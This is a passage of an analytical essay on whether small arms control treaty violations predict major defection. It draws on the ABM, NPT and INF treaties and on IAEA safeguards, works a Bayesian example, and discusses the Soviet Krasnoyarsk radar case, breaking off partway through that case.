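# Whether Minor Treaty Violations Predict Major Defection in Arms Control

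## What separates a minor violation from a major defection?

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons. Most of these treaties have one central promise, supported by working rules about declarations, inspections, notifications and where equipment is placed. States break the working rules fairly often but seldom abandon the central promise. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes outright violations of the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as rare. A government that catches another in a small breach therefore has to decide whether the breach is careless or an early sign of something worse. This decision can have serious consequences. The study notes that states have given violations of these weapons treaties as their reason for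 going to war, as the United States did against Iraq in 2003.

A minor violation is a breach of a treaty rule that does not by itself change the military balance or bring the violator much closer to having a banned weapon. A major defection means abandoning a treaty's core obligation, openly or in secret. Military planners worry most about breakout, a rapid move from apparent compliance to a banned capability, because it leaves the other parties little time to react.

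### Three agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It forbade a defence of the whole national territory but let each side defend two sites against missiles, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that large early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward because a radar looking across the interior could track incoming missiles and guide interceptors towards them. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

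The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the standard safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including material that the government has failed to declare. A state can break its safeguards agreement without building a bomb or intending to build one, and many of the hard cases arise for this reason.

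The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each country send inspectors to the other to watch. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) states that the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers by the end of May 1991. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

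### What "minor" can mean

Officials call a breach minor for at least three reasons. The rule broken may be a technical one that is not central to the treaty's purpose. The breach may lack what analysts call military significance, meaning that it doesn't change what either side could do in a war. Or the offender may have corrected the breach soon after someone complained.

Early Soviet conduct under the INF Treaty mostly fits all three descriptions. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reviewed the six violations listed in a US presidential report of March 1993 and judged none of them militarily significant. Soviet crews had carried missiles on their launchers in transit, which the treaty did not allow, though the Soviets themselves had notified the Americans of nearly 200 such trips. Soviet data from the summer of 1988 contained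 errors, and two SS-12 missiles turned up at a base where they should no longer have been. Hafemeister attributed most of the violations to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, under a complicated treaty that a decaying state found hard to administer.

One item on the list fits less well. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk. They objected to the US procedures, which the Americans then modified. The dispute was settled quickly by diplomatic standards, but while it lasted the inspectors lost one of their checks on what was leaving the plant, and the settlement could not restore that check retroactively.

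Elsewhere the meanings come apart altogether. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was a clear breach of the ABM Treaty's siting rule, though Hafemeister, like Podvig and Woolf, doubts that it had much military value. A different sort of mismatch appeared in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23 missiles which Washington had not known it possessed. There were 72 of these missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of them a party to the INF Treaty, and Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. The legal case was weak enough that the US government alleged only a "probable" violation, of the procedures for eliminating re-entry vehicles. It nevertheless concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. (The Americans had avoided asking about such arrangements, Hafemeister points out, partly because they did not want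 to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned.)

Military significance is also a matter of judgement, and people have judged it differently. The Heritage Foundation's Cold War paper *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25 missile and a set of missile-tracking radars. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) raised the possibility that incremental violations could alter the military balance even if no single one did. In treaties with many members, the judgement also depends on which member is making it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observed that Middle Eastern parties to the NPT had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states little interest in restoring Iraq's.

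### Material breach, diversion and non-compliance

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A material breach gives the other parties grounds to suspend or end the treaty. The definition depends on the importance of the provision, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough. A government could also commit a material breach without a major defection, for example by locking out inspectors when it had no weapons programme to hide.

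The vocabulary is less settled for nuclear safeguards. In *IAEA safeguards*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Carlson (2022) called it surprising that nobody had established accepted definitions of "diversion" and "non-compliance", the two terms on which the system depends. This is partly because the terms come from different documents. The IAEA's 1956 Statute uses only "non-compliance", while the NPT and the 1972 model safeguards agreement use only "diversion". Carlson concedes that vagueness may seem useful because it gives the IAEA's Board of Governors flexibility in complicated cases, but he thinks inconsistency could undermine the system's credibility.

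The IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board formally finds a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, it must report the state to the UN Security Council. Carlson counted six such findings by 2022. He infers that non-compliance must mean a material breach, since an ordinary bookkeeping lapse would hardly belong before the Security Council.

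The IAEA's 2001 glossary described diversion roughly as the physical removal of nuclear material from a place where inspectors were monitoring it. Carlson considers this description too narrow, because a state could then escape the ban by never declaring its material. He defines diversion as the use of nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the state has declared it.

Such a purpose is hard to prove, because inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon. The diplomats who drafted the model agreement knew this, so they made its objective the timely detection of diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", which spares the agency from having to show what a government wanted the material for. Another paragraph of the agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". In Carlson's view, the evidence must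 still make diversion more likely than not, since the balance of probabilities is the usual standard in international fact-finding, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

The two tests can lead to different results. If the evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance of diversion, the agency cannot verify that there has been none, yet diversion is still less likely than not. The wording of the agreement would let the Board act in such a case, but Carlson's standard would not. Where a government refuses to cooperate at all, he accepts that the Board need not assess how likely diversion is, because the refusal is itself a material breach.

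Most safeguards problems never get that far. Carlson distinguishes discrepancies, which officials clear up readily, from anomalies, which could indicate diversion and may go to the Board if unresolved. When a state has failed to declare material or activities, he presumes at the start that the failure may be part of a diversion strategy, and the state has to show otherwise. It may be able to show that staff misunderstood the rules, or that its regulator lacked training or independence. Carlson found all of these weaknesses in South Korea and Egypt, whose undeclared work came before the Board in the 2000s. The Board considered both cases very serious but made no finding of non-compliance in either. An undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plant, which could supply the material for a bomb, would be much harder to explain away.

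Four months after Carlson's paper, the IAEA published a new edition of its glossary. It widened the definition of diversion to cover any nuclear material that a state should have placed under safeguards, and it defined non-compliance as a violation of a state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, with no threshold of seriousness. This is far broader than Carlson's reading, but it is not binding because, according to the foreword, the glossary has no legal status. Experts also describe past cases differently. Carlson includes Romania and Libya among the six findings, whereas Revill and colleagues, following Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, list both among the breaches that were not called "non-compliance".

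According to Carlson, signs of weapons-related research are among the factors that should make the Board more likely to issue a finding. If states with findings then turn out to have had bomb programmes, that is partly because the Board selected them for signs of weapons work. The correlation would therefore be little evidence about safeguards breaches in general.

### The verification standards of Nitze and Baker

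American officials asked, more practically, which violations a verification system had to detect. In the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), they considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, defined "effective verification" similarly at the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty. He said that if the Soviets moved beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should find out soon enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". A system could miss minor violations and still meet this standard.

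Others in the administration wanted a stricter standard than military significance. They believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even when the breach posed no military risk, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. The Congressional Research Service found that the two standards differed less in practice than in theory, because officials who testified for a treaty tended to rely on military significance.

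In 1992, at the hearings on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that the verification system should also detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk" to American security. Hafemeister records both statements in a note.

A government might pay inspectors to look for violations that do not endanger it because tolerating cheating is politically damaging, and this reason holds even if small breaches predict nothing. But Baker asked for patterns and described the risk as not immediate, which suggests that he expected marginal violations to help predict later danger. If so, his criterion rests on an assumption that is plausible and widely shared. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty*, for example, considers the parties' compliance history in judging whether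 verification is effective, along with the risk that cheating goes undetected before a breakout. The historical record can test the assumption.

Official testimony in *The New START Treaty*, on the agreement that followed START, returned to Baker's idea, referring to activities that posed no immediate risk but could matter if they went undetected. But the same testimony described most of the compliance issues under START as differing interpretations of its complex inspection rules. If START was typical, a system sensitive enough to detect marginal violations will mostly detect disagreements over what the rules mean.

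### Three claims that are easily confused

People who say that small violations lead to large ones may have any of three claims in mind.

The simplest claim is that states that commit minor violations go on to major defection more often than states that do not. Testing this requires a count of both groups but no theory of motives. The count has to include states that broke small rules and then did nothing worse, which are easy to forget because little happened.

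A second claim is that the small breach is the visible part of a large one already under way. A few grams of undeclared plutonium, for example, might have come from a hidden reprocessing plant. Carlson's presumption about undeclared material is a claim of this kind. Inspections or archives can settle such a case, because the claim depends only on whether the hidden programme existed on the day of the breach.

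The remaining claim is that leaving a small breach unpunished causes a large one. It is usually traced to Fred Iklé, a strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. In an article the following year, which Roberts revisits, Iklé argued that restoring the pre-treaty military position would not be enough, because a cheat who faces nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé wanted the injured party to show that it would spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

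The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations even when it detected them. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft rates effective response as probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) says that treaties without effective verification have both encouraged violations and inhibited responses to them.

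Iklé, however, was writing mainly about a ban on nuclear tests, under which one secret explosion would have been serious. His argument applies to a late notification or a misplaced missile only if leaders who get away with a small breach expect to get away with a large one. They may not, since the other side has much more reason to react to a large breach.

Each claim implies a different response. If the claim about sequence is right, analysts should raise their estimate of a later defection. If the breach is part of a hidden programme, inspectors should look for the rest of it now. If impunity is the danger, governments should penalise the breach even if the state has no hidden programme. Historical cases are hard to use to distinguish between the claims. When a government punishes a small breach and no defection follows, the case counts against the claim about sequence, but it is also what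 we would expect if punishment deters defection. And when investigators uncover a secret programme years after a small breach, a chronology of discoveries will list the breach first, even if the programme began earlier.

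## Why might a small breach reveal anything about a large one?

Historians can sometimes establish from archives whether a small breach came from a secret programme, but usually only years later. A government that has just discovered the breach must estimate the danger before then. To do so, it needs to know how often states heading for a major defection commit breaches of this kind, and how often other states do.

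### Bayes' rule and an invented example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how likely a major defection seemed before anyone knew of the breach. A sensible starting point is the base rate, or how often members of such treaties defect. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the breach if the state is a defector, divided by the probability of the breach if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the revised estimate.

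Suppose that 5 per cent of a treaty's members will defect, and that 80 per cent of the defectors and 30 per cent of the other states commit some minor violation. The prior odds of defection are 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 30, or about 2.7. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 0.14, so a state that commits the violation has about a 12 per cent probability of defecting.

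Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such states, 50 would defect, and 40 of those would commit the breach. Of the 950 that would not defect, 285 would also commit it. So 40 of the 325 violators would defect. An official who wanted a firm response could truthfully say that the breach had more than doubled the risk, and a colleague who opposed one could reply that about seven in eight violators never defect. A clean record would lower the estimated risk of defection from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

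The table keeps the prior at 5 per cent and the defectors' breach rate at 80 per cent, and changes only how often the other states commit the breach.

| Non-defectors that commit the breach | Likelihood ratio | Chance of defection after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 12% |
| 10% | 8 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 81% |

The answer ranges from 5 to 81 per cent even though 80 per cent of defectors commit the breach in every row. If all of them did, the original 12 per cent would rise only to 15. The answer therefore depends mostly on how often states that never defect commit the same breach. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, examined Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea to learn how governments respond to violations. Those cases suit that purpose, but we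 can't estimate from four notorious violators how often ordinary states break the same rules.

The estimate after a breach also depends on the prior. The hypothetical breach would raise a prior of 20 per cent to 40 per cent, but a prior of 1 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Two analysts can therefore agree about a breach and still disagree about the danger because they started with different opinions of the state.

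Likelihood ratios for repeated breaches can be multiplied only if each breach adds new information. If each did, and carried the same ratio of 2.7, two breaches would bring the estimate to 27 per cent and three to about 50. But a badly run ministry that reports late this year will probably report late next year, so its tenth late report adds almost nothing. James Baker's "patterns of marginal violations" are worth watching for only if honest but careless states seldom produce the same patterns.

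### Rival explanations of the same breach

How often innocent states commit breaches depends on why states commit them. A breach has at least six possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations about what the state will do next.

The most alarming explanation for a small breach is hostile intent. In this case, the state plans to abandon the treaty, and the breach is either preparation or a visible sign of work already under way. Observers should then expect further breaches that all contribute to the same weapon, and they should expect the state to resist any question that might expose it.

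A state may also commit a small breach to find out how much the others will tolerate. Doing this in small steps is usually called salami tactics. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, applied the idea to the superpowers. He wrote that an intruder could begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then increase the intrusion by imperceptible degrees, so that the other side never faced a dramatic challenge. The tactic works because commitments have limits. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that many territories are not worth a war.

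We would expect a state that uses small breaches to test for a response to take a slightly larger step after each one that goes unanswered, and to stop or retreat when challenged. But Maass lists the ability to undercut fears of future predation among the conditions that make salami tactics attractive to an expansionist state. A skilled prober will therefore choose breaches that look like other states' breaches, which makes forecasting harder.

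Probing a treaty's limits need not lead to defection. In the early years of the 1972 Interim Agreement on strategic arms, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them, although the agreement forbade deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) compares this to Soviet testing of treaty limits and suggests that both sides expected some of it. A later treaty banned shelters that impede satellite verification.

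Sometimes a government breaks a rule because obeying it is expensive or politically awkward. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, describe this in trade agreements. Leaders know that a recession may make protection for some industry very valuable to them, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow an occasional breach. A government that commits such a breach does so deliberately but doesn't want to wreck the agreement. It should return to compliance when the pressure eases, though if the pressure is permanent, the breach will probably continue.

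When a treaty rule is ambiguous, one party may see a breach where the other sees none. The Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, but the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty prohibited testing anything that counted as a "component". A special legal unit in the Defense Department therefore checked each planned test against detailed internal rules. It usually approved the tests because the devices were too limited, in power for instance, to work as components. But outsiders could not necessarily observe those limits, and the rules were secret. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. When ambiguity is the cause, the accused state is likely to defend its reading openly, and the dispute is likely to remain confined to the same clause until the parties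 clarify it.

Breaches caused by weak administration are especially common where a treaty requires a state to do something rather than refrain from it. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, as it required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Rich states also fail at such tasks. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries had export controls meant to prevent this. Breaches caused by incapacity should be scattered across many rules, including rules that the state gains nothing by breaking, and they should become rarer as the state receives money and training.

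A military or weapons laboratory may also commit a small breach without its political leaders. Chayes and Chayes write that a bureaucracy will probably contain both opponents and supporters of a treaty, although they expect the opponents mostly to argue over interpretation. If leaders did not know of the breach, a complaint should visibly surprise them, and they should then stop the activity. If they try to stop it and fail, any forecast of a larger breach depends on who is winning inside the government, and the leaders' intentions become a poor guide.

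These causes can also combine. Chayes and Chayes concede that a state's reading of an unclear rule often mixes good faith with evasion. An official might exploit an ambiguity because obeying the stricter reading would be too burdensome, and then notice that nobody objected.

### Are most breaches innocent?

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom violate treaties deliberately, and that most apparent violations come from ambiguous language, limited capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They compare treaties to speed limits on American interstate highways, where traffic averages perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police rarely stop anyone for it. In the terms of the invented example, they believe that a high share of innocent states commit breaches. If they are right, the average breach should change a forecast very little.

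Their evidence for this is thin, as they partly admit. They say that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, so they treat a tendency to comply as a useful assumption. For the claim that wilful violations are rare, they appeal mainly to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". They also discuss treaties of every kind, and an environment ministry's inability to count refrigerators is a poor model for an army's decision to hide missiles.

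They don't conclude that every breach is harmless, and they recommend persistent questioning, which they call jawboning. The other parties ask the state to justify its conduct and address each excuse by clarifying the rule or offering technical help. This should resolve most innocent cases, and a state that still persists has no explanation left except a deliberate violation. The questioning raises the likelihood ratio by adding evidence, because innocent states are much less likely to refuse to comply after their excuses have been addressed than to commit the original breach.

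Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is generally good but dispute what it means. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She finds few mistakes at concerts in either her own district or one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to violate constantly.

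Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Much of the arms control they examined was shallow by this measure. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze the number of American land-based missile launchers at the existing level and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. The second strategic arms agreement, SALT II, required reductions in launchers and bombers but allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues treat the INF Treaty and START as deeper, but find it hard to say by how much, because the Soviet system whose plans they would use for comparison no longer existed.

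They also deny that breaches are usually accidents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Confusion about the rules does not explain such a discrepancy. But an Italian ship exceeded its announced size by the same proportion, and two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each when the treaty allowed 33,000. Three governments with quite different ambitions all built oversized ships, so an oversized ship is weak evidence of which government will abandon the treaty.

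So the two sides disagree about motive more than about prediction. Evidence that a breach was deliberate makes it more worrying because it rules out some innocent explanations, but the violator may still have acted for convenience or to test how others would respond. Neither article gives a count of violators that went on to major defection.

### Good behaviour when temptation is low

The argument about depth implies that a clean record is weak evidence when a rule requires only what a state would have done anyway, because future defectors and honest states will both obey it. The likelihood ratio of good behaviour is then close to one, so ten years of it leave a 5 per cent estimate of the chance of major defection at about 5 per cent. Chayes and Chayes, who don't otherwise share the suspicions of Downs and his colleagues, illustrate the problem by asking how to count Iraq's unbroken respect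 for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

Serious tests of a promise may be rare. According to Chayes and Chayes, the political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient and the government faced a serious question of whether to comply. A long record of compliance can therefore include very few occasions when the state had much reason to cheat.

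Downs and his colleagues model the temptation to cheat with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A cut of 5 per cent will hold if a country that cheats then loses two periods of cooperation. Even if one violation ends cooperation for ever, the deepest cut that can hold is about 37 per cent. A country that kept the 5 per cent agreement would gain by cheating on a much deeper one if the punishment were the same.

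Bad records can mislead in the same way. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where almost nobody could check, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. After 1978, the rules required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which officials in port could easily inspect. Detention cost operators about $20,000 a day per ship, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit the ease of monitoring, while Downs and his colleagues insist that the threat of detention was also essential. On either account, a forecast based on the owners' earlier conduct would have wrongly predicted widespread evasion of the new rules.

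Arms control forecasts have to allow for similar changes. A new weapon or a threatening neighbour can make defection much more attractive without showing up in the compliance record. In 1996, Downs and his colleagues thought the nuclear non-proliferation regime was showing signs of weakening because the relative cost of nuclear weapons had fallen.

### What a deceiver can fake

A state that plans to defect knows that others are watching for small breaches, so it can try to avoid committing them. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a relevant distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a review of his work, he separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices of its likely behaviour, which are too costly or too integral to its character to fake easily.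 Yarhi-Milo summarises the reasoning behind later theories of costly signalling: an action that costs nothing gives no credible information about a state's plans, because it could come equally from a state with benign or malign intentions (a likelihood ratio of one, in Bayesian terms).

A government with a secret programme can easily submit its declarations on time and answer letters politely, and it has more reason to take care than an honest government does. Suppose careful cheats were common enough that only 20 per cent of defectors committed the hypothetical breach, against 30 per cent of other states. A breach would then lower the estimated probability of defection from 5 per cent to a little over 3. Monitors who relied on such breaches for warning could also miss a defector that kept its records in order.

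Other rules are ones a cheat cannot obey without giving itself away. Admitting inspectors to a building is a minor inconvenience for a state with nothing to hide, but it would expose a state with a secret weapons plant there. Breaking such a rule is therefore closer to being an index. But innocent states sometimes refuse access to protect military or commercial secrets, or over procedure, as Soviet officials did when they stopped the X-raying of missiles at Votkinsk in 1990. The more often innocent states refuse, the less a refusal reveals.

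### What a violator expects after detection

Iklé argued that detection alone would not deter a violator, and he also considered which penalties might. In his 1961 article, as Roberts recounts, he expected world opinion to have little effect because people would forget violations so quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

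Strict enforcement should make breaches both rarer and more informative. When governments expect no penalty, cautious and careless states will break small rules, and so will dangerous ones. The prospect of a severe penalty will stop many of the cautious states and make the careless ones take more care, so the states that still break the rules are more likely to be dangerous. If strict enforcement reduced the share of innocent states committing the invented breach from 30 to 10 per cent and did not change the share of defectors committing it, the same breach would imply a 30 per cent chance of defection instead of 12.

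Iklé thought that a violation should convince others that the violator's intentions were not peaceful. This inference is reasonable for the secret nuclear test he had in mind, but less so for a breach that an official could commit by mistake.

His argument also complicates the use of Bayes' rule. In the invented example, the breach was a clue to a course the state was already following. If impunity encourages violators, that course depends partly on how the other parties react. The government would then need to estimate the probability of defection twice, once assuming it protests or imposes penalties and once assuming it does nothing.

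A breach could also help bring about a defection by another country, even if the first violator goes no further. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, argues that many states will keep an agreement only while enough other members do. How many is enough varies by state, and news of violations can convince a state that too few others are complying, leading it to violate the agreement too. His analysis of violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime strongly supported this.

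Before the Soviet Union built its radar near Krasnoyarsk, it had placed others at sites arguably too far from the border to comply with the ABM Treaty, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes report speculation among Cold War analysts that those sites were a deliberate test, and that the lack of an American reaction contributed to the decision to put the next radar even further inland.

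## What did the Krasnoyarsk radar foreshadow?

Soviet documents and memoirs that became public after the Cold War let us check whether Moscow put a radar near Krasnoyarsk to test American tolerance. They also bear on a more serious fear, that the radar was part of a plan to defend the whole country against missiles. The ABM Treaty existed to prevent such a defence, so building one would have been a major defection. American intelligence agencies estimated the chance of that defection in 1982, before they knew about the radar, and again in 1986 and 1988, so we can see how much their forecast changed after they discovered the breach.

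### Why the treaty kept early-warning radars at the border

A missile defence needs interceptors to destroy incoming warheads and radars to guide the interceptors. The large radars take the longest to build. Nitze and Timbie wrote in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September 1988 memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, that both sides had recognised this in 1972 and had limited radars in the treaty for that reason. A country that already had suitable radars might deploy interceptors quickly and leave the other side little time to respond, whereas having to build the radars first would give the other side years of notice, since satellites can easily see a construction site of that size.

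Both countries also wanted large radars for early warning of an attack, so Article VI(b) allowed new ones only on the border, facing outward. A radar on the northern coast that faces out to sea loses sight of warheads coming over the Arctic as they pass overhead and descend towards targets further south. An inland radar can follow them further down and send the tracking data to more precise radars, which guide the interceptors.

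Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that an enemy could quickly destroy any of these radars in a war. In his account, the siting rule was meant to ease worst-case assumptions. By keeping early-warning radars at the edge of its territory and strictly limiting battle-management radars, each government showed that it accepted being vulnerable to the other's missiles.

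The treaty's siting rules exempted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, if their purpose was to track objects in outer space. The same radar could therefore be legal or illegal at an inland site, depending on how its owner meant to use it.

### The discovery and the cover story

In 1983 an American satellite on a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union photographed a huge radar under construction, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*. The site was at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. A newspaper report from the mid-1980s, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, gave the radar's size as 479 feet by 288 (about 146 metres by 88). It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Siberia towards Alaska, so it failed both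 parts of the siting rule.

The Heritage Foundation wrote of "unambiguous signs of Soviet nuclear warfighting preparations" and complained that the Reagan administration had said nothing. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) dates the formal accusation to later in 1983, the year Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American programme to develop missile defences. The administration at first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation and later dropped the qualification.

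Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was partly true, because the Soviet Union also used its early-warning radars for space surveillance. But *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that the radar was a Daryal, the same type as the acknowledged early-warning radars at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan. The Soviet answer failed because this meant the radar was an early-warning radar too.

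Few American experts accepted the Soviet explanation, even among those who most wanted to preserve the treaty. Paul Warnke, who had been President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, testified to Congress at least twice that the radar was a violation. Gerard Smith, who had led the ABM Treaty negotiations, said the same in print, as did Robert McNamara and George Kennan. An early exception was the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), which held that the dispute came down to "a question of the interpretation of intent". The exemption for space-tracking radars did make purpose legally relevant, but the radar's design was good evidence of its purpose, and anyone who knew the Pechora radar could recognise the design.

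By the mid-1980s, there was broad agreement in Washington that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but disagreement about what the breach meant.

### Could the radar have guided a missile defence?

The Defense Department took the more alarming view. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that radars of this kind "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". If so, the Soviet Union had started with the part that takes longest to build and could add the interceptors later. Some experts thought the radar could help coordinate the interception of warheads aimed at missile fields in the south-western Soviet Union.

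The CIA agreed that the radar was illegal but was less sure about its military use. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported what agency officials had told Congress. Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, said the radar could send tracking data to other radars, which would direct interceptors at incoming missiles. He added that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to have a nationwide defence. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that such radars were large, fixed and open to direct attack, and that nuclear explosions might black them out. He doubted that a defence relying on a few of them would be worth having, and said analysts disagreed about how suitable the radar was for missile defence. Officials told Gordon that a classified 1984 assessment had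 identified some of the same weaknesses.

Podvig's technical data show why the radar would have needed support from other radars. Daryal radars used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 metres and had a receiving antenna 80 metres across. The Don-2N radar near Moscow, which the Soviet Union designed to guide interceptors, used a wavelength of about a centimetre and antennas 16 metres across. The width of a radar's beam, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. The Daryal beam was therefore a little over one degree wide, or some 20 kilometres at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. The Don-2N beam was a few hundredths of a degree wide, or less than one kilometre at the same distance. Signal processing can locate an object more precisely than the width of the beam, but the difference in design is still large.

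In September 1987, Soviet officials let a US congressional delegation inspect the unfinished station. The visitors found no sign that the builders had hardened it against nuclear attack, and they thought it was unlikely to be a radar for directing interceptors. This supported Gates's doubts about the radar's usefulness in a war. But a poorly protected radar could still have been part of a weak missile defence, so the visit could not establish what the Soviet leadership intended.

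There was also a simpler explanation for the location, which Gates gave in *The Soviets and SDI*, a speech of November 1986. Of nine new Soviet phased-array radars, most duplicated or supplemented the coverage of older ones, while the Krasnoyarsk radar closed the last gap in early-warning coverage. A country would have needed a radar facing north-east whether it wanted only early warning or was planning a nationwide defence, so the antenna's direction did little to distinguish the two. The inland site was the suspicious feature, and American analysts could not tell from a photograph why Soviet planners had chosen it.

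### Why the Soviet Union built it there

The Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1979, four years before its discovery. The radar was part of a plan, which Podvig describes, to create a ring of early-warning coverage. The plan called for completing the radars at Pechora and Gabala and building a series of new ones, including one at Yeniseysk, the Soviet name for the Krasnoyarsk site.

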